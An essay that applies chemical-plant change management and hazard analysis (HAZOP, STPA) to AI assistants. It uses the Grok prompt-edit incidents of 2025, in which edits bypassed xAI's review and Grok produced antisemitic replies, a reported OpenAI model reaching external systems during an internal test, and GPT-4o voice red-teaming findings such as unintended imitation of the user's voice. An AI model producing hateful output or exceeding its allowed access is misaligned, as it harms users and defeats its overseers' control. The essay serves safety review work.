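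The Board concluded that MOC must cover abnormal situations, changes to procedures and departures from standard operating conditions, as well as physical alterations. It wanted operating procedures to set clear limits for each process variable so that staff would know when to stop and call for a review. OSHA's rule already required plants to record such limits, but a temperature limit would have done little at Equilon, where the sensor readings were low enough to seem safe. The useful warning sign was that the drum had not received the steam and water that normally cool it.

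People dealing with abnormal conditions can still have time for paperwork. At Equilon, about 37 hours passed between the power failure and the fire. The Board found that there had also been time in its other case, an explosion six weeks earlier at the CONDEA Vista detergent plant in Baltimore. A reactor there had become plugged with sludge. A chemist and an engineer did tests and calculations, recommended adding water, watched the temperature settle and went home. Two supervisors then agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam, and one of them left the night shift a one-line instruction to use steam, without saying that the burst should be short. The night shift injected steam continuously, and within minutes the reactor exploded, injuring four people and causing an estimated $13 million in damage.

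### What "in kind" could mean for an assistant

The exemption works in plants because a part's design specification gives its material, dimensions and pressure rating. An assistant's developer has exact copies of every file, but usually has no equally exact specification of how the assistant should answer. The developer could define "in kind" in two ways.

A definition based on files exempts a change only if the model, the instructions and the other parts stay identical. Moving the same assistant to equivalent servers would be exempt, as in AXA XL Risk Consulting's hardware example, but changing one word of the system prompt would need a review. Software can apply this definition automatically. A definition based on behaviour would exempt any change that kept the assistant's answers within stated limits. This is closer to what users care about, but the developer would have to test the new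 version to find out whether the change was exempt, and that testing is most of the work of a review.

The case for the strict definition is that small edits to a prompt can have wide effects. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". The New York Times reran Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with system prompts from different dates and asked each version 41 political questions. According to The Decoder, one question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May 2025, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, which included an instruction to give politically incorrect answers, it took a position. The prompts may have differed in other ways too, so the experiment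 does not isolate the effect of a single line.

A newly trained model released under the old name, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, clearly fails the strict test because its weights are different. A company that judged the model by its name would repeat the purchasing department's mistake with the double-strength material. Exempting the model because it is better would be just as wrong. Its average scores may have improved, like the life of the stiffer gasket, but it still runs with the system prompt and safety filters that engineers adjusted to the old weights.

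A new default setting is easier to approve without a review. Suppose 2% of users have chosen a playful persona and the company now makes it the default. The persona's text hasn't changed since reviewers approved it, but it will now reach the other 98% of users, who did not ask for it and may be using the assistant for more serious things. The strict definition would trigger a review only if it covered settings as well as the model and prompt. AXA XL Risk Consulting's table supports including settings, since it lists switching on an existing control strategy as a change.

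Widening the age group may change only the sign-up page. The plant rule is little help here because it covers changes to the process and its facilities, not changes in who is exposed. If a school opened beside a chemical plant, the rule would not require an MOC review. The plant might not assess the risk to the school until it next updated its process hazard analysis, which it must do at least every five years. An assistant's developer would have to write the intended users into the specification, so that admitting 13-year-olds to a product for adults counts as a departure from it.

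When a user writes a persona, the developer's files stay the same, but the assistant receives instructions that nobody at the company has read. Reviewing each persona would be impractical. Plants have a similar problem with raw materials that vary between deliveries, and they solve it by setting limits. AXA XL Risk Consulting, for example, exempts a change of concentration from review if it stays within the operating range. A developer could likewise review the persona feature once, decide what a persona may alter, and treat anything beyond that as abnormal operation. But concentration is a single number, and it is much harder to set limits on what a user might write. Memory has the same difficulty, since saved notes can alter an assistant's behaviour without a new release.

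### Grok in May 2025: a rule that somebody bypassed

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X tagged it in posts with questions about other things. According to xAI's explanation, reprinted by VentureBeat, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes and acknowledged that this edit had bypassed it.

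A trigger rule therefore covered the May edit, but it would have worked only if the person making the edit had followed it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports an earlier case in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that described Musk and President Trump as spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee's unapproved prompt edit. In a since-deleted post preserved by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison, he wrote that the employee had pushed a change "that they thought would help" without asking anyone. Chemical plant workers who skip the form often give the same reason.

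After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, monitor Grok's answers around the clock and add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. The checks are the most useful measure because they do not depend on employees' goodwill. A fitter can always install the wrong valve, but a software company can make its systems reject any edit that a second person has not approved.

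It is hard to judge how much the old process was at fault. VentureBeat noted that xAI had not named the person responsible, shown exactly what changed or explained how the edit got past the approval process. xAI's review was voluntary in practice if anybody could publish a prompt without approval, but if only one employee had special access, the remedy is to remove it.

### Grok in July 2025: a change by another route

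The second incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. By the next day Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that handles a post before the model receives it. The update did not change the underlying model, but it mistakenly added a set of old, discarded instructions to the model's input. It was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

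xAI's engineers looked for the cause by experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions. They identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together, by xAI's account, these made Grok put engagement ahead of its other values and echo whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

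A rule that required review of edits to the prompt file would have missed this update, because an engineer could make it without opening that file. xAI said it ran tests on new models and on Grok's specialized prompt before release, but did not say whether anyone had run them on this update. To cover such an update, the rule would have to apply to any code that can alter the text the model receives. Engineers may not realize that their code does so, but a program could assemble the full input before and after each update and flag any difference, including the lines added here.

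The old instructions also resemble the last row of AXA XL Risk Consulting's table, which says a plant should review equipment that returns to service after a long break if the rest of the unit has changed in the meantime. xAI had presumably written the instructions for an earlier version of Grok, so even a record of past approval would not have made them safe to bring back.

xAI's account is open to doubt. Willison searched the history of the prompts xAI had published since May and did not find the line about political correctness. It was probably missing because xAI copied prompts to the public page by hand, a step Willison urged the company to automate. Before the apology, Willison had suspected a different instruction, which was in the published prompt and told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. This may be the same change that the New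 York Times dated to 6 July. If so, two similar changes went live within about a day of each other, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. xAI's experiments could have separated their effects, but the company published only its conclusions.

Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt, since prompt edits do not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. On that view, the fault lay in how xAI had trained the model, and the update exposed it. Both explanations can be true, just as a weak pipe and a rise in pressure can together cause a burst. A review of the July update would still have been worthwhile because it would have prevented this particular failure.

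xAI made further changes within days. On 9 July it released a new model, Grok 4, which according to Fortune (2025) came without the safety report that leading developers usually publish. xAI claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details. Willison (2025) records what happened next. Users who asked Grok 4 for its surname found that it searched the web, where it picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk had said. xAI added lines to the prompt to stop both, and later extended one of them with the words "even when asked". These edits were repairs, and a plant would have to review them like any other change. Kletz's newsletter is full of accidents that began with a repair.

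The two incidents and the cases above suggest a broader review trigger for assistants. It would include any change to the model's weights, the text it receives by any route, its filters and default settings, its intended users, or the limits on what they can customize. The Equilon incident suggests also including unusual conditions that arise without any change by the company, such as a sudden flood of people trying to provoke the bot.

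### What triggers a review today

The large developers publish frameworks that explain when they assess their models for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company plans to comply with California's frontier-AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It supplements OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) serve similar purposes. The law also contains triggers. The EU's AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for certain changes to high-risk systems, and California has separate laws for frontier models and companion chatbots.

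| Framework or law | What prompts an assessment or report | Does a new feature on an unchanged model count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework | Deploying a covered model; possibly an updated model or a suspected material change in risk; a decision every six months on whether to update the report | Only if it materially increases severe risk |
| Anthropic | A report every three to six months; an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | Not by itself |
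| xAI | A full assessment at least yearly; possibly smaller ones after an updated model, a serious incident or a material increase in risk | Only if it materially increases risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, or a change of intended purpose | Rarely, because most general assistants are not classed as high-risk |
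| California's frontier law | Releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one | Doubtful, because the trigger is a change to the model |
| California's companion-chatbot law | No particular change; operators have standing duties, such as a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | No |

None of these is a general rule for reviewing features, and the developers do not present their frameworks as one. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. An assistant that gave slightly worse advice to millions of lonely people could do a great deal of harm without causing an incident of that size. Anthropic notes that its usage policy and research on societal impacts deal with other risks. The companies may also have internal launch reviews that these documents do not describe.

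Under OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks, a new feature can trigger a review if the model's "use or integrations" into the company's systems materially increase risk. The wording is nearly the same in both, probably because both companies wrote their frameworks to fit the European code. In principle it could cover memory or voice, but someone has to judge whether the feature increases risk before the company reviews it. The test in a plant is easier to apply, because a supervisor can compare a brass valve with a specification for steel without knowing what the brass might do. If the supervisor first had to show that brass was dangerous, the valve would probably be installed before the review.

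The triggers also do not require a review, because both companies write only that they "may" carry out smaller evaluations at these points. OpenAI does commit to updating its report on models subject to the AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. But it can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month.

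Persuasion is the listed risk closest to voice and personas. In its framework, OpenAI describes its assessment of harmful manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release, which it suggests may suit the problem better than evaluating models before deployment. That is reasonable for covert political campaigns, which depend on who uses the model, but less convincing for a persona that the company designed and could test on volunteers before release.

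xAI counts system prompts among its safeguards because they instruct the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it does not list edits to them as a trigger for review. Anthropic's policy is closer to the plant rule. If one of its risk reports describes a safeguard, the company will either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures, and it aims to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. But it generally reports these departures in the next risk report, which may be months after the change.

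These rules also change quickly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal test. The incident prompted a review, as incidents often do in chemical plants. In August the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the Preparedness Framework.

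If xAI repeated the July 2025 update today, its framework would probably not require a review beforehand. The model would be the same, and the engineer responsible would have no reason to think the update materially increased risk. Even if a company did review it, someone would still have to see the danger in an instruction to reply "just like a human".

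## What a hazard review finds and what it misses

A trigger gets a change reviewed, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers find the hazards. At the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, staff recognized a change, filled in the forms and collected the approvals, but the change led to two deaths twelve years later.

### Williams Geismar

The plant makes ethylene and propylene, raw materials for plastics. Two reboilers heat one of its distillation columns, which separates propylene from propane. Each reboiler is a steel shell with thousands of tubes inside. Hot water runs through the tubes and boils the propane around them. In the original 1967 design, both reboilers ran all the time and opened directly into the column, so a relief valve on top of the column protected them from excess pressure. But the column had to shut down whenever a reboiler clogged and needed cleaning.

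CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) reports that in 2000 managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including these two reboilers. Staff could then shut off one reboiler, clean it and keep it on standby while the other ran. But closing the valves also cut that reboiler off from the relief valve.

Williams carried out the change in the wrong order. Fitters installed the valves while the unit was down, between 4 January and 20 February 2001, and the pre-startup safety review took place on 1 February. The MOC began on 2 March, when the unit had been running with the new valves for more than a week, and Williams approved it on 6 April. Anyone who objected by then would have had to argue for shutting down a plant that seemed to work.

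Six departments (operations, maintenance, technical, environmental, safety and project engineering) went through a checklist and marked each item yes, no or not applicable. One item concerned car seals, devices that lock a valve in position. Sealing the right valves open would have preserved the route to the relief valve, but the reviewers marked that the valves did not need seals. They also decided that the change needed no full hazard analysis and that the existing procedures were adequate. The relevant procedure, a generic one from 1996, had a diagram that showed the propane inside the tubes and the hot water outside, the reverse of the real arrangement. The CSB concluded that the reviewers had concentrated on documents and maintenance for the new valves and had not considered how the valves would affect the rest of the process.

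Managers approved the 21-question pre-startup form although nobody had answered the questions about whether a hazard analysis was complete and whether the path to the relief valves was open.

Both forms therefore had a prompt pointing towards the hazard. Part of the problem was that the MOC checklist named one remedy, the car seal, so a reviewer could answer without picturing what would happen if someone heated a closed reboiler.

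Williams had several more chances to find the mistake:

- Later in 2001, a team analysing the hazards of the whole process considered what would happen if the reboiler valves were shut when they should be open. It predicted a minor upset.
- In 2006, a team that was paying special attention to excess pressure found the hazard. It recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler, under the false impression that both reboilers normally ran together. Staff sealed a valve only on the running one, without an MOC review, and in January 2010 they marked the recommendation complete.
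- In 2008, a contractor's engineer who was checking the relief valves found the hazard again and emailed a project engineer at Williams. The company took no new action because it thought the 2006 recommendation would deal with it.
- In 2011, another team read in the tracking system that both reboilers had seals. It did not go and look, and it rated a burst "improbable".

By 13 June 2013, one reboiler had been on standby for 16 months. Staff believed it held only nitrogen, but liquid propane had entered, perhaps through a valve that leaked or was opened by mistake, or by some other route. The shell had no gauge that might have warned them. That morning, the flow of hot water through the other reboiler dropped, and a supervisor went to find out why. At 8:33 he probably opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler. The propane expanded but could not escape, and about three minutes later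 the shell burst at a pressure of at least 674 pounds per square inch, more than twice its rated maximum of 300. The explosion and fire killed the supervisor and an operator, and 167 people reported injuries.

Foreseeing this required no new science, since liquids expand when heated. The 2006 team found the hazard that the 2001 reviewers had missed, probably because it was looking for one particular kind of hazard, as ICI's engineers had been when they designed their bypass in 1972. This supports putting specific harms on a checklist, but it doesn't support relying on review alone, because people identified the hazard twice and it was still there in 2013.

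After the explosion, Williams put a relief valve on each reboiler. CCPS's general figures assume that a relief valve fails about one time in a hundred when needed and a car seal one time in ten. Williams also replaced its old way of reviewing changes, in which a folder passed from desk to desk, with a meeting to which every department sends someone. An employee told the CSB that one person's question often prompts another's. That is plausible, and CCPS recommends reviewing in teams, but the evidence is the opinion of people who work there, and the decision to bypass the reactor at Flixborough also came out of a meeting.

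### CONDEA Vista

At CONDEA Vista, the chemist and the engineer examined the hazard before anyone acted, and they ran a test. The sludge that blocked the reactor came from a change three months earlier, when the plant stopped adding the catalyst aluminium chloride and began making it inside the reactor from powdered aluminium. The powder was denser, so the stirrer could not keep it moving and it settled at the bottom.

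The chemist first put fresh aluminium powder in water and saw no reaction. A sample of the sludge did react, giving off heat and a white gas, hydrochloric acid. The chemist still considered water the right solvent. The engineer calculated that a large surplus of water, eight parts to one, would absorb the heat if operators added the water as fast as possible.

The CSB's bulletin *Management of Change* explains why the test was misleading. Gas could escape freely from the sample, but the reactor was much more enclosed and held far more sludge. The plan would also work only if the water went in quickly and without a break. The steady temperature reading that reassured the two experts meant little, because the sensor sat in a stagnant pipe between the reactor and another vessel.

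The reactor exploded only after the night shift injected steam, which neither of them had proposed. But a better test might have shown everyone on site how dangerous the sludge was.

An assistant's developer can make both mistakes. Suppose testers run 1,000 simulated conversations with distressed users and see no harmful reply. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures over ten million such conversations, even if the simulated users behaved exactly like real ones, which they probably won't. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), an article on chatbots and mental illness, warns that in-house tests may not carry over to real use. A developer can also measure the wrong thing, for instance by using satisfaction ratings to judge whether users are coming to harm.

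### Checklists, what-if studies and HAZOP

Engineers have several methods of looking for hazards, which differ mainly in how hard they push reviewers beyond what they already have in mind.

A checklist is the quickest kind of hazard review. It turns past accidents into questions, so it works well for hazards that somebody has met before. But it omits anything its author did not think of, and people can tick the boxes without thinking.

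In a what-if study, a team that knows the process writes its own questions, such as "What if someone sends hot water to the standby reboiler?" For each question, it records the consequences, the existing protection and any action needed. The team can go beyond a standard list, but it cannot tell when it has asked enough, and the results depend heavily on who takes part. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight practitioners, one of whom described a designer whose colleagues left him out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

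A HAZOP makes the questions systematic. The team divides the plant into sections and states the design intent of each, meaning what should happen there. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" with properties such as flow, pressure and temperature. Each combination describes a possible departure from the intent, and the team looks for its causes, its consequences and the protection against it.

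The shell of the standby reboiler at Williams was meant to hold nitrogen at low pressure, with no heat. Considering "other than nitrogen", a review team would ask what else could get in, and would find that propane could enter through a leaking valve without any instrument detecting it. "More temperature" would lead the team to consider hot water in the tubes, and "more pressure" to consider liquid expanding in a closed shell. The team would then look for protection and find a relief valve on top of the column, with two closed valves between it and the shell. It would probably recommend a relief valve on the shell itself.

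The method looks infallible only when applied to an accident that has already happened. A review team has to go through the same steps for every section of the plant, and most combinations lead to nothing. The 2001 team at Williams also considered the right departure, valves closed when they should be open, but identified the wrong consequence and went no further.

HAZOP also needs a clear statement of what the system is meant to do. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using it partly for that reason when they analysed AI coding agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. The objection is strong for a whole language model, because nobody can write down what it should do in every conversation, but weaker for a single feature with a written specification, such as memory.

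### STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. At Williams the hazard was a vessel that could fill with liquid and had no open path to a relief valve.
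2. Draw the control structure. This shows who or what gives instructions to what, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a program or a whole department.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write requirements to prevent it.

The third step uses four standard types of unsafe action. The table applies them to an operator who opens the valves between a reboiler and its column, and to assistant software that shows a user a crisis line number.

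| Type of unsafe action | Opening the reboiler's valves to the column | Showing a crisis line |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Hot water flows while the valves stay shut | A suicidal user never sees the number |
| Given, but wrong | The operator opens them while the reboiler is apart for cleaning | The number is for another country |
| Wrong time or order | The operator opens them after the hot water | The number appears after a long discussion of methods |
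| Too short or too long | The operator closes them while the water is still hot | The number appears under every message, and users stop noticing it |

STPA also examines what the people in the system know. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), analysts look for missing or unclear feedback, a mistaken picture of how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or instructions. All three were present at Williams, where the supervisor had no gauge to read, the reboiler supposedly held nitrogen, and the procedure's diagram was reversed. The CSB could not establish why he opened the valves, but an analyst using STPA would have asked beforehand what an operator at the valves could see.

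Google uses the method on its own software. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone, 2024) describes a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service does not use all of it. In 2021 the program received figures that were too low for an important service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could object, but it sent no notice, and the reduction caused a significant outage when it took effect. Engineers had put a lot of work into the formula and much less into the data that fed it, which Falzone says is common.

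An assistant's developer would have similar trouble with rollback. Speakers at SREcon (2025), a conference for engineers who keep online services running, used rollback as an example of a control action. The controller was the engineer on duty, who watches for response errors and checks whether they coincide with a new version. That works for a release that crashes, but an assistant that gives bad advice in a friendly tone produces no response errors, so the engineer would have no reason to roll it back unless the company had built another source of feedback.

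### What happened when researchers tried this on AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a model that gives early warning of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The losses it considered ranged from a patient's death to a loss of creativity. Many of the hazards arose from interactions between the model and the people around it. For example, the sepsis model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor misunderstood the alert. In one scenario for the image generators, the analyst responsible for safety requirements had too little time to review the data before launch.

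The finding most relevant to MOC is a scenario the researchers considered specific to AI, in which existing safeguards fall behind when a model is retrained, updated or used more widely. Carlucci and colleagues found much the same in 2026 with a different method. For example, when a company replaces a model overnight, its monitoring is still tuned to the old one. The agreement is encouraging, although Carlucci and colleagues knew the earlier work and cite it.

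It is harder to say whether any of these hazards are real. Rismani and colleagues checked theirs against published research and with experts, but not against incident records. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a hypothetical company whose coding agent might leak secrets, so there were no incidents to compare the hazards with. Carlucci and colleagues write that they have not confirmed that their hazards occur in practice, and they add that other analysts would plausibly produce a different list. None of these studies looked at memory, voice or personas in a consumer assistant.

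The closest thing to a check on the method is a Google pilot that Mylius describes. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is useful evidence that the method can find real problems, but Google had chosen the method and made the judgement in hindsight. Google has since found hundreds of scenarios in other systems, and Falzone estimates that each analysis takes engineer-weeks. The article gives no figure for how many of these scenarios would ever have caused an outage. A long enough list will include the next accident by luck, so a fair test must also count false alarms.

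Such a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give an assistant feature's pre-launch description to several teams unaware of what happened next, then compare the hazards they list with the harms that followed. Such teams would be hard to recruit for famous cases, and a language model trained on the news coverage could not be used.

Organizations usually skip this work because it takes too much time and effort. One person Martelaro and colleagues interviewed had devised a hazard analysis method that a company liked but found too complicated for its timetable. Another complained that as soon as you finish a review, you have to start again. Interviewees also said some organizations avoid looking for hazards because a written record could make them culpable.

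Language models could do much of the analysis. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose using them to carry out parts of STPA, with people checking the critical steps. Carlucci and colleagues had a model suggest scenarios and treated the results as candidates. But automation also introduces hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools, and one problem it identifies is a report being emailed with unresolved errors. Managers at Williams did something similar when they approved a form with blank answers. Automating the analysis would also produce longer lists for people to read.

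### What could serve as a safe operating limit

Plant reviewers can rely on known physical limits and calculations, an advantage that better review methods cannot supply. They know that the reboiler's rated pressure is 300 pounds per square inch, and an engineer can calculate how far propane expands as it warms. Nobody can calculate how a warmer tone will affect a lonely user. Plant knowledge has gaps too, since the sludge at CONDEA Vista surprised two experts and the nitrates at Flixborough surprised everyone. But the reviewers at Williams failed to use knowledge that was available, and the knowledge an assistant's reviewers need may not exist yet.

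Carmakers have faced a version of this problem. They define an "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which an automated feature may run. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of hands-off driving, which a manufacturer might limit to divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. The car has to recognize such a road by itself, and if it is wrong, the driver may let go of the wheel when it is unsafe to do so. An ordinary safety assessment had put this function in the lowest category because the driver remains responsible, but a second type of assessment found that it could still cause severe injury.

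An assistant's developer could set several kinds of limits, and could start with harms that are already documented when choosing which ones to cover. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found users becoming dependent on companion apps, and chatbots flattering users or replacing professional care.

| Possible limit | What the developer would measure | Main difficulty |
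|---|---|---|
| Flattery | How often the assistant agrees with a simulated user who is wrong | Nobody knows what rate is safe |
| Response to a crisis | How often it directs a simulated user in danger to human help | Real people do not follow scripts |
| Heavy use | The share of users who talk to it for more than a set number of hours a day | Data arrive only after release, and heavy use may be harmless |
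| Tested range | The conversation lengths, languages and ages that the tests covered | Software can count messages but has to guess a user's age |

The last of these is the closest to an operational design domain and probably the easiest to adopt. If testers have never gone beyond 50 messages, a conversation of 500 is outside the tested range, whatever the assistant says in it. The company could then extend its tests, shorten the conversations or accept the risk, knowing that it was making a choice.

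A developer without an absolute standard for flattery and crises will be tempted to require only that each new version be about as good as the last. If each weekly release may be half a percentage point worse than the one before, the assistant could be 26 points worse after a year without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the same baseline avoids this drift.

### Whether it is enough to raise the question

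A defender of MOC can reply that reviewers only have to raise the right question, not predict what an assistant will do, because testers can then find the answer. This is a much lower standard. A chemist can ask whether the sludge reacts with water without already knowing that it does.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) shows how a hazard reviewer's question can be turned into a test. The researchers started from real cases in which chatbots had been linked to harms such as suicide and psychosis, and simulated conversations using clinical models of how each condition progresses. They collected 51,693 harmful replies and sorted them into 15 patterns of failure. A developer could run a similar set of tests on every new feature to see whether any pattern had become more common, without reviewers having to guess in advance which one would.

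For harms that are already known, I think this reply succeeds.

It is weaker for new ones. The researchers could build their tests only after people had been harmed, so a feature that creates a new kind of harm would pass all of them.

Williams is a harder case for someone defending hazard review, because the checklist included an item on sealing the valves open and the reviewers marked "no". The form did not require them to explain how the reboiler would relieve its pressure instead. At CONDEA Vista, the chemist asked a good question but answered it with a test that did not resemble the reactor. Raising a question therefore helps only if someone has to answer it with evidence from conditions close to real use.

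The wording of the form can help with this. A reviewer can tick "Is the tone appropriate for vulnerable users?" in a second, but needs test results to fill in how many of 500 simulated users the assistant encouraged to stop taking their medication, how long the longest conversation was, and who read the failures.

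## Voice and hazards foreseen before launch

In August 2024 OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card*, a hazard review of the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. It includes test results for most of the hazards it names. The model is now old, so what the reviewers foresaw can be compared with two years of later research.

### What changes when an assistant speaks

Early voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were chains of separate programs. One transcribed speech, another generated a text reply, and a third read it aloud. A speech-to-speech model replaces the chain with one neural network that takes in sound and produces sound. GPT-4o took 320 milliseconds on average to respond, about as long as a person does in conversation. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "full-duplex" systems that can listen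 and speak at the same time.

Suppose a user says "I'm fine" while crying. A chain that transcribes speech for a text model passes on only the words. This loses the emotion but makes the chain easier to police, because a filter on the transcript checks everything the model receives. A speech-to-speech model also receives the tone of voice, the accent and background sounds such as a television. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) describes this extra information as the promise of such models, since a transcript loses emotion and emphasis. A developer can still transcribe the conversation and run its old text filters, as OpenAI did, but those filters check only part of the model's input and output.

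A speech-to-speech model also generates the sound of its reply, so it can whisper, sing or start speaking in someone else's voice. When a text model passes its words to a separate text-to-speech system, it cannot alter the voice that reads them.

Speech also gives users a stronger sense that they are talking to a person, even when they know they are not. Citing earlier research, Gausen and colleagues explain that listeners automatically treat intonation, accent and emotion as signs of who is speaking and what they intend. They add that researchers still know little about how people experience full-duplex speech.

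### How OpenAI looked for hazards

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside "red teamers" for GPT-4o, people who try to make a product misbehave so that its developer can fix it. Together they spoke 45 languages, and they worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. The first ten had single exchanges with an early version of the model. In the last phase, 65 held live conversations through the iPhone app. OpenAI released the text version in May, while the testers were still working on the voice.

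OpenAI turned many of the testers' findings into measurements it could repeat on later versions. It also reused its written safety tests by converting the questions to synthetic speech, playing them to the model and scoring a transcript of the reply. This produced a large number of tests with little effort. But as OpenAI acknowledged, synthetic speech may not represent the tones of voice, background noise and cross-talk of real use, and a transcript does not record an odd sound or the wrong voice.

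### Hazards that OpenAI named and controlled

| Hazard | Main control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the user or another person | Preset voices only; separate software stops the reply if the voice changes | Caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests |
| Identifying people by their voices | Training to refuse | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% |
| Guessing a speaker's traits, such as intelligence or religion | Training to refuse, or to hedge about traits such as accent | Correct responses rose from 60% to 84% |
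| Speaking content that is banned in text | Existing safety training, and a filter on transcripts | 93% of replies not unsafe, against 95% in text |
| Erotic or violent speech | A filter on the transcript of the user's request | No figure |
| Serving some accents worse | Training on varied voices | No significant difference across the voices tested |
| Singing copyrighted music | Filters for music; an instruction not to sing during the first limited release | No figure |

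The control on voice imitation is the best of these. In rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI trained it to keep to preset voices recorded with actors, then added a separate classifier that compares the voice with the chosen preset as the model speaks and cuts it off if they differ. Like a relief valve, the classifier works regardless of what caused the fault. It also stops some replies unnecessarily, since 4% to 5% of the deviations it flagged in tests were false alarms. Its detection score was perfect, but OpenAI did not say how many samples it tested, so readers cannot tell whether the test was large enough to reveal rare misses.

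The drop from 95% to 93% means that unsafe replies rose by two-fifths, from 5% to 7% of the total. OpenAI again gave no sample size, so the difference may be due to chance. OpenAI concluded that refusals learned in text carry over to speech. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a later set of tests for speech models, supports this conclusion, finding that leading models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text.

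The 98% figure for speaker identification is less reliable. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tended to refuse one speaker-verification task but answer another that was fundamentally the same. A high score on a developer's own questions may therefore not hold for other versions of those questions.

The accent result is narrower than it seems, because OpenAI's 27 voice samples came from people in a wide range of countries but were all in English. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that checks on Somali-speaking patients after surgery and misses a warning sign. Hussein proposes that clinicians decide before testing which failures are critical, and that any such failure can block the launch, however good the average score is.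 Nobody has tested the scheme, but it addresses a weakness of averages like 84% and 93%, which don't show how bad the remaining failures were.

OpenAI also tested whether the voice could change people's political preferences, in a study of more than 3,800 Americans. Conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person, and its recorded clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings. A week later, the effects were below one percentage point in size. The voice was low risk under thresholds that OpenAI had registered before the study. Persuasion was the only voice-specific hazard on the list for which OpenAI described a limit set in advance.

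### Hazards that OpenAI named and left open

Testers noticed that the model's safety training seemed to work less well with poor audio, noise or echo, or when someone interrupted a reply. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and listed the problem among the risks for which controls were "nascent or still in development". Most of the measured tests used clean synthetic speech, so, like the sludge test at CONDEA Vista, they left out conditions that matter in real use, such as noise in a kitchen or on a bus.

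The other open hazard was emotional reliance. Some early users spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it; one told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases seemed benign but needed more study. It said some users might come to need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also warned that the model's memory of personal details could add to the risk of dependence.

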